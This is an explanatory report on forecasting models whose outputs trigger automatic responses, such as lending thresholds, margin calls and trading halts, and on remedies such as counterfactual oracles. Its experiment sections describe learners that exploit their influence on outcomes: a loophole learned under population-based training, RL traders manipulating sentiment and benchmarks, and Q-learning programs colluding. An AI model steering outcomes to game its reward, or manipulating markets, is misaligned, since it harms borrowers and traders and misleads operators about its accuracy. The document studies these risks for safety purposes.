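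Suppose a lender's risk score always equals x, a measure of the applicant's debts, and defaults rise one for one with x. The debts may account for the whole increase, or they may account for 80 per cent of it while the score adds the other 20 per cent by raising the interest rate. Both explanations fit the records equally well because the score never differs from x. They imply different outcomes only if the lender changes its model.

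A learner can also overestimate its influence. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took American census data on income and simulated forecasts that influenced people's outcomes by a known amount. They trained a second model to predict each outcome from the person's characteristics and the forecast. When the forecasts came from a fixed linear formula, the second model attributed the entire outcome to the forecast. When a different forecasting model replaced the formula, the second model predicted badly and did worse than a model trained without the forecasts.

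Randomness solves this problem by giving similar people different forecasts. Even a small amount was enough in the simulations, which used 200,000 training records. The amount matters more with fewer records, because halving the size of the variation means a learner needs about four times as many records for the same precision. But a lender may be unwilling or legally unable to randomise, since random forecasts would mean random interest rates.

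Discrete outputs can make a forecast's effect measurable without any randomness. Two companies may be almost identical but fall on either side of the line between two credit grades. If everything else about companies changes smoothly across that line, a sudden jump in defaults there must come from the grade. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, measures the effect only near the line, unless the grade's effect is the same for companies with different characteristics.

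A consumer's threshold creates the same kind of break, even if the published score is continuous. At the threshold, the chance of default jumps by q1 − q0 if a program applies the rule every time, but by only a fifth of that with the reviewer who mostly uses other evidence.

Influence is therefore easiest to learn when a slightly random predictor feeds a consumer that follows a strict rule. The learner benefits from a consumer that responds the same way every time, but it also needs variation in the forecasts to learn from, which a deterministic predictor would remove.

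However, an inconsistent reviewer can help a learner in one way. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that randomness in the decision can replace randomness in the forecast if the records include the decision. A loan officer who treats similar applicants differently for no good reason is in effect running an experiment on them. But if the officer's reasons relate to the applicants' real risk, comparing those applicants becomes misleading.

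The paper's remaining solution requires the forecasting model to be more complicated than the relationship it forecasts. Suppose defaults would rise in a straight line with debt if there were no forecast, but the model's forecasts follow a curve. Any trace of that curve in the default records must then come from the forecasts. This works for a deterministic model, but only if someone knows that the underlying relationship is a straight line, and few people could be sure of that for credit risk.

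Repeated forecasts offer another way to overcome the obstacle. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, studied online platforms whose recommendations depend on users' latest behaviour and on the platform's own previous recommendations. If the platform responds to outside shocks to users' behaviour, shocks in two successive periods are enough to identify the recommendations' effect, even if the platform follows a fixed formula. A shock in only one period is generally not enough.

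The Value-at-Risk model described earlier has a similar memory, because it gives 94 per cent of the weight to its previous forecast. Two days with the same price change can therefore have different forecasts, depending on what happened the day before, and a learner could compare the sales that follow. But Cheng and colleagues assume that the earlier shock affects users only through the latest behaviour and recommendations. That assumption often fails in markets, because a large shock can keep prices volatile for days whatever the risk model forecasts.

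These results concern what could be learned from the records in principle. A training method may still miss the pattern, especially if it only fits forecasts to past outcomes and never compares what different forecasts led to.

### What can keep influence hidden

When triggers are rare, a learner gets few examples from which to detect its influence. In Herpfer and Maturana's sample of loans, a borrower had a 2.6 per cent chance of a downgrade in an average quarter, so observing 25 downgrades would take about 960 quarters of borrower records. Even 25 would be enough only if each downgrade changed the chance of default by 40 percentage points, which an ordinary pricing grid does not do. If the event being predicted is also rare, the learner needs far more data. By a Columbia University rule of thumb, detecting a halving of a rare risk takes about 50 events in the untreated group, which means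 2,500 companies in each group if 2 per cent of companies default. A model that scores thousands of trades a day can therefore discover its influence on prices by trial and error much more easily than a rating agency can discover its influence on defaults.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, built a tool to detect such influence. Instead of using the usual model, it gives opposite labels to two groups of incoming cases and swaps the labels at regular intervals. If the labels have an influence, the mix of incoming cases should shift after each swap. The researchers had to simulate the influence because they knew of no real dataset in which anyone had detected it. Longer intervals between swaps made the influence easier to detect. The tool did much worse when outside shocks came more often than the swaps. It also struggled when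 it shared the work with a fixed model whose influence had already pushed the data into a stable state, because nothing further changed. In credit card records where only 0.172 per cent of cases belonged to the rarer class, it failed however strong the simulated influence was.

Consumers can also change while a learner is learning how they respond. RavenPack's subscribers relied more on its scores when the scores had recently been accurate, so a predictor's influence may grow as its record of accuracy improves. A lender that notices a model gaming the lender's threshold may move the threshold or stop using the model, and the learner's earlier evidence then no longer applies.

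Delay harms a learner much more when an opponent may choose the results. Joulani and colleagues found that it then multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove a bound for that case in which the part due to delay grows with the square root of the total delay. If each result arrives equally late, quadrupling the number of rounds doubles that part of the bound, whereas it would not grow at all with unchanging responses. A fast response therefore helps a learner most when the consumer keeps changing its rules.

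The scoring date determines which effects training can reinforce. Training on five-second price changes, for example, would reward a mistaken RavenPack score for a movement that mostly disappears within two minutes. Early scoring can also miss an effect or get its direction wrong. On 2 November 2022 the US Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.75 percentage points, but in the half-hour around the announcement traders lowered their expectations for rates 3 and 12 months ahead. *Estimating the Effects of Monetary Policy* (Dilts Stedman, Lusompa and An, 2025) points out that this half-hour ends before the chair's press conference begins, and that someone who measured only that window might conclude that the announcement had loosened financial conditions.

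A lender faces the same choice over a longer period. If it scores default forecasts after one year, the score will reflect a collateral call that bankrupts a borrower within a week, but not a higher interest rate that causes a default in the third year.

Training a model only on events that happened before it produced any output removes the reward for influence. Nothing the model publishes can change those events, so q1 equals q0 for every question. The records may still reflect the influence of earlier predictors. For example, a model might learn that companies with junk ratings default more often, partly because of rating triggers. That helps it forecast defaults but does not train it to cause them. This protection weakens once the operator chooses between versions of the model by their live results, because each version may have affected the outcomes it is judged on.

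A language model might not need trials. If it had read AIG's August 2008 report to investors, which estimated what a downgrade would cost, it could infer much of a rating's influence before rating any company. Explicit rules make influence easier to discover because a contract or a program's published code spells out the response, whereas nobody can read in advance how a committee will react.

Knowing about its influence would change a model's forecasts only if the model also tended to choose outputs for their effects. Training on settled questions does not directly reward that tendency, but a model could learn it from other tasks in which its outputs affect the result.

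## Experiments with learners whose outputs move the outcome

To test whether a learner will exploit its influence on the outcome, researchers build a small artificial environment that rewards doing so. The results depend as much on the training method as on the reward.

### A prediction test with a loophole

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a program predict two random numbers in every round. Both numbers averaged zero, so zero was the best honest prediction for each. But a prediction above 0.5 for the second number made the first number exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error of 1 on the first, for a total of about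 1.25.

The program did not learn to use the loophole under ordinary training, which adjusts it after each batch of errors. A dishonest prediction raises error at once and lowers it a round later, and this method never connects the two. The program did learn to use the loophole when the researchers added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and the best fifth periodically overwrite the worst fifth. Copies that happened to use the loophole had lower errors, so they were kept and duplicated.

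In a second test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its reward by half a point in the current round and lowers it by one point in the next. The researchers trained the program to value only the current round, so it should always defect.

| Training method | Two-number test | Cooperate-or-defect test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ignored the loophole | Almost always defected |
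| Ordinary training within a large, selected population | Often used the loophole | Often cooperated |
| Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns | Not tested | Cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs |

Q-learning went wrong because it usually repeats its last action. Rounds in which it cooperates therefore tend to follow other rounds of cooperation, and rounds that follow cooperation bring higher rewards. Its estimate of the value of cooperating now thus includes a benefit that came from the previous action. A forecaster that publishes similar forecasts day after day could make the same mistake, so scoring each forecast only on its immediate result doesn't reliably remove the reward for influence.

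A third experiment simulated a news site whose program predicted what kind of article each visitor would click. Showing visitors an article raised their interest in that kind, and visitors who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the program accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted visitors' interests further. The extra change appeared only in programs that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. The simulation guaranteed some change whatever the program did, so the finding concerns how fast and how much the audience and its interests changed.

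Population-based training resembles a company running several forecasting models live, dropping the worst and copying the best. The resemblance is closest when each model has its own customers or region, because each keeps the benefit of its own influence. Models that forecast the same share price would all gain if one of them made the price easier to predict, so selection would favour that model less. To weaken this kind of selection, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. This brought behaviour in the first two tests close to that under ordinary training, but it did not work well on the simulated news site.

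### Measured influence in online search

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the learner's influence in a system people use every day, whereas the researchers in those earlier experiments set it themselves. A search engine's ranking is partly a forecast of which result the user wants, and clicks are one way to score it. Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension that could rearrange their search results before the page appeared. It chose an arrangement at random for each search and took about 40 milliseconds, too short to notice. Over five months, the study collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99 per cent of them on Google.

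The result that Google ranked first received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place, 24 per cent when the extension swapped it with the second result, and about 16 per cent when the extension swapped it with the third. By the rule of thumb described earlier, a learner would need only about 100 searches per arrangement to detect the 19-point difference between the first two figures.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. For an engine that learned only from clicks, the data could therefore confirm any of these rankings, much as the borrower's forecasts of 0.10 and 0.60 were both self-consistent. But Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than the results that replaced it, so the clicks also contained information about what users wanted.

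Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as the largest average change that a platform could cause by altering its algorithm. The measured effect of any one alteration is a lower bound, because another alteration could have a larger effect. For example, on searches where Google showed a shopping box, demoting the first result by one place and adding the box and adverts reduced that result's clicks by 66 per cent.

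The researchers recruited the volunteers through personal contacts and email, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect for British users in its competition case against Google. The study is good evidence that a ranking can strongly influence clicks even when people decide what to click. If a program had always opened the first result, that result's share of clicks would have fallen from 100 per cent to zero when it was swapped out of first place. The study doesn't show a learner using a ranking's influence, because the extension chose the arrangements at random.

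### Simulated traders

The ordinary learners in the 2020 tests missed the loophole because the results used to train them did not include its benefit. A trading program's profit, by contrast, reflects the effect of its own actions on prices, and in later experiments such programs learned to use that effect without any selection between copies.

One of these experiments included an automatic reader. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) simulated a trader trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward. The trader output an order and a tone for a social media post, which a language model then wrote. About once a minute, a second program scored the tone of recent posts and traded accordingly. The first trader's only reward was the change in the value of its holdings, and it had no information about what its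 outputs meant.

Byrd replayed real orders for eight companies' shares and an index fund on five days. When the second program could read the trader's posts, the trader's average profit per session rose from about $533 to $803, and profit rose for seven of the nine securities. The second program's average loss grew by 14 per cent.

These results are less secure than they look, because Byrd tested the trader on the same hour of trading that it had learned from. Without the posts or the second program, the trader made more than $500 on average in sessions it had learned from and about $20 in new ones. Profits also varied so much that the gain from posting is only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, though matching them day by day might give a firmer result. The program that read the posts followed a fixed rule, so it could not learn to rely on them less.

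Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether a reinforcement-learning trader could discover how to profit purely from its own effect on prices. They designed the simulated market to make this possible. The trader trained on 500 simulated trading periods without being given a model of how prices responded. The researchers compared it with a conventional method that was given the right equations but had to estimate their parameters from data.

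| Volatility | Result |
|---|---|
| Low | Both could profit, and the conventional method did better |
| Intermediate | The learner profited and beat the conventional method |
| High | No method made a statistically significant profit |

Tsaknaki and colleagues based the high-volatility setting, the realistic one, on Microsoft's shares. The intermediate volatility was less than a fifth as high. Even a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market made no significant profit at high volatility over 1,000 tests, so the noise may have hidden a small gain as well as preventing the learner from finding one. The reward given at each step also encouraged the learner to trade in one direction, which a reward given only at the end would not have done.

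A trader may also accept losses in a market to move a benchmark it profits from elsewhere. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), the manipulator did worse in the market, but its gain from the benchmark rose significantly. The trader is in a similar position to a forecaster whose pay depends on a published price, except that it moved the benchmark with orders instead of forecasts.

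Several learners can also distort prices together. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders who each know something about an asset's value. A large order reveals more of that knowledge and moves the price against the other traders. A separate Q-learning program controlled each trader, and the programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. They learned to trade more cautiously than competing traders should, and earned more. As a result, prices contained less information about the asset's value.

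Dou and colleagues found two routes to this result. When prices were informative, the programs learned to stay cautious after a moderate price movement and to trade aggressively after a large one, which punished any program that had stopped being cautious. When prices were too noisy for that, the programs still became cautious, because an aggressive order sometimes does badly by chance, and a program that then stops choosing it gets no further results to correct the first one. Noise therefore doesn't always protect a market from learning programs, since these behaved much as if they had agreed to cooperate even when noise kept them from learning how the others responded.

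Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that these programs made none. That is a fair point about the word, but prices lose information whatever the behavior is called.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms whose programs repeatedly set the price of a product. The programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36 per cent of simulations they learned punishments that made a one-round departure from those prices unprofitable. Running 50,000 rounds would take about 14 hours at one round a second, or 137 years at one a day.

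Real traders may also use the same model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that programs running the same model may make the same errors, and that a market able to absorb random errors might not be able to absorb shared ones.

All these traders earned money from price movements, so the results apply most directly to a firm that publishes forecasts and also trades on the reaction. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy gains nothing from a price movement unless it brings the outcome closer to the forecast or makes the outcome easier to predict.

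### Language models trained on outcomes

Some language models now receive that kind of reward, usually the negative Brier score, which is the squared error from the earlier examples with its sign reversed. When a forecast does not affect the outcome, the model maximises its expected reward by reporting its actual probability estimate.

Most of this training uses events that are already over, which gives the model no reward for influencing them. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) hid later information from the model, asked for a forecast and scored it against what had happened. The training improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, by 27 per cent and halved its calibration error, and the trained model outperformed a related model seven times its size. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends outcome-based training to an agent that researches the same event on several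 dates.

Earlier gains were smaller, at 5 to 10 per cent of the Brier score according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), which also warns that prolonged training can push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent. A model with that fault would more often set off a trigger with a 90 per cent threshold, even if it had learned nothing about the program reading its forecasts.

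*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models on events that had not yet happened. At 8 p.m. each day, the system collected about 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. Each model had to search the web before answering. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes, discarded the roughly 36 per cent of questions that still had no available answer, and updated the model on the rest.

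Three small open models trained this way for eight days. Han and colleagues tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, and accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over that period. On a separate set of harder questions, some of the trained models beat GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, with web search. These results compare language models with each other, so they don't show how well the trained models forecast compared with people.

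Forecasts can't influence events that have already happened, but live training removes that protection. In this experiment the forecasts presumably still had no influence, since they went into a training record and no program acted on them. Many of the outcomes, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, would also be hard for anyone reading a forecast to change. But one sample question is about which words Google will use on its next earnings call, and a few executives could easily change that.

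Even if an operator connected these models to a program that acted on their forecasts, the training method would weaken the reward for influence. Each model answers every question four times, and training reinforces the answers that score better than the others. If the operator published one of the four and it made the event easier to predict, all four would benefit because they are scored against the same outcome, so the published answer would gain little advantage. In the earlier example of a lender whose interest rate makes the chance of default 0.10 + 0.5p, this comparison would push forecasts towards the accurate 0.20 instead of zero. The reward for influence would return if the operator kept whichever version of the model had the best live results, as population-based training does.

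### Whether deployed forecasters do this

None of these studies documents a forecaster in commercial use that has learned to exploit an automatic consumer. The closest documented behaviour comes from human committees at rating agencies, which downgraded companies less readily when a downgrade would cost the company more.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, because few people have looked and the behaviour would be hard to see. Trading firms and lenders keep most of their records private. Their staff would have little reason to investigate a model that had made its forecasts come true, because it would look as if it had become more accurate. If someone thinks there is an even chance that a certain model exploits its consumer, and an inquiry would detect such exploitation only one time in ten, an inquiry that finds nothing should lower that estimate from 50 to about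 47 per cent.

Language models would be easier to test, since a researcher can ask the same question twice and mention in only one version that a program will act on the answer. A different answer would not by itself show exploitation, because an accurate forecaster has to allow for the program's reaction. In the lender's example, a model told that the chance of default will be 0.10 + 0.5p should answer 0.20 if it forecasts accurately and zero if it minimises its error.

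## Ways to slow, soften or cut the automatic link

The lender in the last example can keep its model from drifting towards zero by training it differently. Changing what its software does with each forecast also limits the damage from honest mistakes. The most drastic remedies remove the automatic response, as when section 939A took credit ratings out of American federal rules or when a lender has a person review each score. Milder remedies keep the response but change how the machine reads the forecast, which rule it applies, what action follows or how the forecast is scored.

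### Checking the source

A program can wait until a second source confirms a forecast before acting. Suppose that each of two sources gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days and catches 90 per cent of real events. If their errors are independent, a program that needs both will respond to a false alarm on only 0.01 per cent of days. But it will catch only 81 per cent of real events, and it has to wait for the slower source.

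It is hard to guarantee that news sources are independent. In April 2025 Reuters picked up a false tariff headline from CNBC, so a program that counted outlets would have counted one mistake twice. Verifying the sender would have stopped the forged Emulex press release, but not the tweet from the Associated Press's (AP) hacked account or the US energy secretary's mistaken post. The best sign that checks can work is Rogow's report that some programs looked for confirmation of the AP tweet, found none and stopped trading.

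American exchanges have considered a similar check for the S&P 500 index, because a large enough fall in it halts trading across the market. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recommended that a separate organisation also calculate the index. This would guard against a calculation error, but not against wrong share prices, which would presumably go into both calculations. The group also preferred an index to a single fund or futures contract, whose price can be distorted by a temporary imbalance of orders.

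Requiring a second source to agree also makes influence harder to learn. If a second model agrees with only one in five of the first model's triggering forecasts, r falls from 1 to 0.2, and the first model needs about 25 times as many trials to detect its influence. Two copies of the same model would nearly always agree, so the check would have almost no effect.

### Gradual rules, averages and double thresholds

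In the first lending example, a forecast of 0.30 raised the borrower's chance of default from 0.10 to 0.60. The lender could instead phase in the extra interest as the forecast rises. In the table, the chance of default is assumed to rise in proportion to the extra interest.

| Pricing rule | Effect on default of raising the forecast from 0.29 to 0.30 | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| All the extra interest at 0.30 | +50 points | 0.10 and 0.60 |
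| Phased in between 0.20 and 0.40 | +2.5 points | 0.10, 0.27 and 0.60 |
| Phased in between 0 and 1 | +0.5 points | 0.20 |

Both gradual rules limit the harm from a small error, but only the wider one leaves a single accurate forecast. A single accurate forecast is guaranteed only if each extra point in the forecast adds less than a point to the chance of default, so the lender here would have to spread the increase over more than 50 points.

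The wide rule also lets a learner improve its score through small changes to its forecast. Under the single threshold, a model that publishes 0.60 learns nothing from trying 0.59, because both forecasts trigger the same interest rate. Under the wide rule, every small cut improved the score, so the lender's forecasts drifted down to zero. These improvements are hard to detect, however. By Lehr's rule, a learner needs about 15 trials per group to detect the jump at the single threshold, but about 100,000 to compare two forecasts one percentage point apart near 0.20 under the wide rule. If it varies its forecasts by 20 points, about 260 are enough.

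Gradual rules respond less fully to true warnings. Suppose a school phases in extra help in the same way, so that a pupil's chance of dropping out is 0.60 − 0.5p when the forecast is p. A forecast of 0.40 is now accurate, whereas no forecast was accurate under the single threshold. But the pupil gets only 40 per cent of the help and still has a 40 per cent chance of dropping out, compared with 10 per cent with full help.

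Another option is to act on the average of the last five daily forecasts. One faulty forecast then has a fifth of its former effect, and a learner needs about 25 times as many trials to detect the effect of changing a single day's forecast. A bias in the same direction all week still has its full effect, and the rule takes five days to respond fully to a real change.

What the rule averages matters. From June 2010 American exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved more than 10 per cent from its highest or lowest level in the previous five minutes. A new rule, phased in from April 2013, used a 5 per cent move from the average price over the previous five minutes. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, counted 400 pauses on Nasdaq under the old rule and 1,113 under the new one by June 2014. They think the slow-moving average made the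 new rule more sensitive to brief swings. The narrower band explains the extra pauses at least as well. A steady 10 per cent slide over five minutes ends about 5 per cent below its average, so the two rules treat it almost alike, but only the new rule pauses trading after a sudden fall of 6 per cent.

A rule can also have separate thresholds for starting and stopping. If the lender adds the extra interest at 0.30 and removes it only below 0.20, a forecast that wavers between 0.29 and 0.31 no longer switches the charge on and off. The lender still responds to a true warning at once, but the extra interest lasts longer after a false alarm. A forecast of 0.25 can occur with either interest rate, depending on earlier forecasts, which makes the evidence less clear for a learner that ignores them.

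### Delays and trading halts

A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to check the forecast. When Aave's faulty risk feed set off 47 liquidations within two minutes, people took four hours to correct the rate. A five-hour wait before the new cap took effect could have prevented the losses, but people may have noticed the error only because of the liquidations. Even a one-minute delay could make an earthquake warning useless.

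Trading halts, also called circuit breakers, pause trading after a large price move. The case for them is strongest when investors are selling mainly because they expect others to sell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare this to a bank run and describe halts as regulators' standard tool against it. But the prospect of a halt also gives investors a reason to sell before trading stops. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this "magnet effect" in 1994, explaining that as prices approach the trigger, the rush to trade can push them over it.

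China's market-wide circuit breaker, the best-known example, took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the first trigger at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., with about a minute of trading between the halts. By then, share prices had fallen 12 per cent in Shanghai and 15 per cent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

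The regulator suspended the breaker after four trading days. A spokesman said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for the magnet effect in CSI 300 futures trading. The chance of a sudden price jump in any given minute was 0.48 per cent in the ten trading days before the breaker took effect and 1.60 per cent while it was in force. Jumps became more likely as the index approached the trigger. In a comparison period without the breaker, which included a move large enough to have set it off, distance from the trigger level had no significant effect on the chance of a jump.

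This is reasonable evidence that the halt prompted selling, but it rests on only ten jumps. Neither volatility nor the chance of a further fall increased near the trigger. Jian and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without the breaker.

The United States had a similar experience in October 1997. Trading halted for half an hour after the Dow Jones index fell 4.54 per cent. The market closed for the day 24 minutes after trading resumed, with the index down about 7 per cent. As later in China, critics thought the triggers were too low and too close together. The current triggers are falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500, and only the last closes the market for the day.

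The 7 per cent trigger halted trading on four days in March 2020. The index fell further after every halt, to between 8 and 12.2 per cent below the previous close, but never reached the 13 per cent trigger. On another day it fell 6.07 per cent without reaching the first trigger. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of exchanges and trading firms, found no support for a magnet effect (faster selling as the index nears a trigger) at 7 or 13 per cent and drew no conclusion about 20 per cent. Its argument relied on where prices settled, which does not show whether selling sped up just before a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, examined trading just before the halts and found that traders tended to hold back.

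Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, volatility rises sharply near the trigger and makes a halt more likely, and they report that market data support this. Market-wide halts are too rare to settle the question, but the Chinese and 1997 cases suggest that the danger is greatest when a second trigger is close to the first and would close the market for the day. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes basing halts on volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

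Pauses in single shares are far more common. Hautsch and Horvath compared them with similar price moves from before the rule existed. Pauses tended to break price trends, and the orders traders placed during a pause helped predict later prices. But volatility was higher before the pauses and for up to 30 minutes afterwards, and trading costs rose. Hautsch and Horvath cite a study by Brogaard and Roshak, which found that pauses made extreme price moves smaller but left prices reacting too little, which is a drawback when the news is true.

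Market-wide halts offer little protection against most false headlines. The 2013 tweet from a hacked account moved the S&P 500 by less than 1 per cent, far too little to trigger a halt.

### Margin floors and buffers

By charging more in calm markets, a clearing house can soften the margin increases that force traders to sell in turmoil. World Federation of Exchanges' *A Regulator’s Perspective on Anti-Procyclicality Measures for CCPs* describes three methods in European Union rules:

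- adding a buffer of at least 25 per cent, which the clearing house can use up when margins rise sharply
- giving at least 25 per cent of the weight in the model to observations from stressed periods
- setting a floor for margins.

Suppose a model sets the margin at $100 per contract in calm markets and $160 in turmoil. This 60% increase is at the low end of the margin increases for bets on rising Japanese shares in August 2024. The example simplifies the second method by averaging the model's figure with a stressed margin of $200.

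| Method | Calm | Turmoil | Increase | Most that a trader with no spare cash must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $160 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 25% buffer, used up in turmoil | $125 | $160 | 28% | 22% |
| 25% weight on the stressed margin | $125 | $170 | 36% | 26% |
| Floor of $130 | $130 | $160 | 23% | 19% |

All three methods still collect at least $160 in turmoil, so they don't weaken the response to a true warning. However, traders have to tie up 25 to 30 per cent more cash in calm markets.

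A clearing house that wanted to charge $150 in calm markets could either raise the stressed margin to $300 or double the weight given to it to 50 per cent. In turmoil, the margin charged would rise by 30 per cent under the first option and 20 per cent under the second.

Such tools were already widespread when Covid-19 hit markets in March 2020, yet many traders still received large margin calls. In *A CBA of APC*, a Bank of England paper, Murphy and Vause found that the methods differ in cost and in how much they dampen margins. In *Mitigating margin procyclicality*, Kahros and Weissler examined European data on individual portfolios from that period. They found that margins grew little in models with floors, but that the tools' success depended on their settings and on what each portfolio held.

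A margin floor hides some of the forecast's influence from a learner. All risk forecasts that imply a margin below the floor lead to the same deposit, so small changes in those forecasts have no effect. The forecast has its usual effect when it implies a margin above the floor.

Recent international standards concentrate on making margin calls easier to anticipate. In January 2025 the Basel Committee and two other standard setters published ten proposals on what clearing houses disclose and how they govern and review their margin models (BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets*, 2025). In May 2026 CPMI-IOSCO put the relevant proposals into draft guidance and disclosure standards and took comments until 30 June (CPMI-IOSCO, 2026).

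Under the draft described in Regulation Tomorrow's *CPMI-IOSCO consult on updated guidance and public disclosures to implement initial margin* (2026), clearing houses would publish a standard measure of how strongly their margins respond to volatility. The measure would be based partly on the largest margin increase over a set number of days. ISDA (2026), the derivatives industry's trade association, asked for it to cover fixed periods of past stress. ISDA also wanted margin simulators, which let traders estimate future margin calls, to replay a crisis day by day. This information would help traders set cash aside, but it would also make it easier for a learning predictor to discover the link from forecast to forced selling.

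### Training only on forecasts that nobody reads

The remaining remedy leaves the consumer alone and changes which forecasts train the predictor. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call their version a counterfactual oracle, an oracle being an AI system that only answers questions. It works as follows:

1. The predictor produces a forecast, o, of some quantity F.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast.
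3. Otherwise the predictor gets a reward of zero and its turn ends. Only then do people see the forecast.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a score that is highest, on average, when the forecast equals the expected value of F. A forecast that people read can change F, but it earns nothing. A forecast that earns a reward has no readers, so it cannot change F. The best strategy is to report what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of causes and effects, in which the actual state of the world has no effect on the reward.

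Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been and 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. A self-consistent forecast for that company would have been 10.5, but the network was not trained to find it.

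This loss of accuracy matters less when readers want to know whether to act than when they want to know what will happen. The pupil has a 0.60 chance of dropping out without help, so the counterfactual forecast is 0.60, even though no published forecast can be accurate. Publishing it triggers the help, which lowers the pupil's chance of dropping out below the forecast, as the school wants.

The method's main practical weakness is that it learns only from hidden forecasts. Suppose a rating agency covers 3,000 companies and hides 1 per cent of its ratings, and 2 per cent of the companies default each year. The agency would wait more than a year, on average, for one default among the 30 hidden cases. Hiding more forecasts produces more data but withholds more true warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only inside the system's model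 of the world, so nobody has to withhold a real forecast. The result depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads the forecasts.

Leaks can also restore the reward for influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the automatic scoring system must resist manipulation, and that nobody should put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle might forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. Credit ratings would have this problem, because lenders who could not see one agency's rating would use another's, and the missing rating might itself alarm them.

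Even without leaks, the method removes only the reward for influencing outcomes, so a mistaken downgrade would still trigger collateral calls. As with training on past events, a model could still have learned elsewhere to steer outcomes, and choosing between versions by their live results would restore the reward.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Size of the influence | Ease of learning it | Response to a true warning |
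|---|---|---|---|
| Second source | Smaller if the sources are independent | Harder | Later, with more missed events |
| Gradual rule | Smaller for small changes in the forecast | Weaker signal, but a slope to follow | Often only partial |
| Five-day average | A fifth for one forecast, full for a lasting bias | Harder for one-day changes | Full only after five days |
| Separate thresholds | Same at the start, but lasts longer | Harder if the learner ignores history | Prompt start, late end |
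| Delay or trading halt | Smaller if somebody cancels a mistake, larger if traders rush to beat the halt | Usually harder, because other events add noise | Later |
| Margin floor or buffer | Smaller | Harder, and impossible below a floor | Full, but costly in calm markets |
| Training on unread forecasts | Unchanged | No reward for using it | Unchanged, except where the forecast is hidden |

A gradual rule and training on unread forecasts work better together. The rule limits the damage from a mistaken forecast, which the training does not do. The training removes the rule's main drawback, because the model is not rewarded for adjusting its forecasts to change the response.
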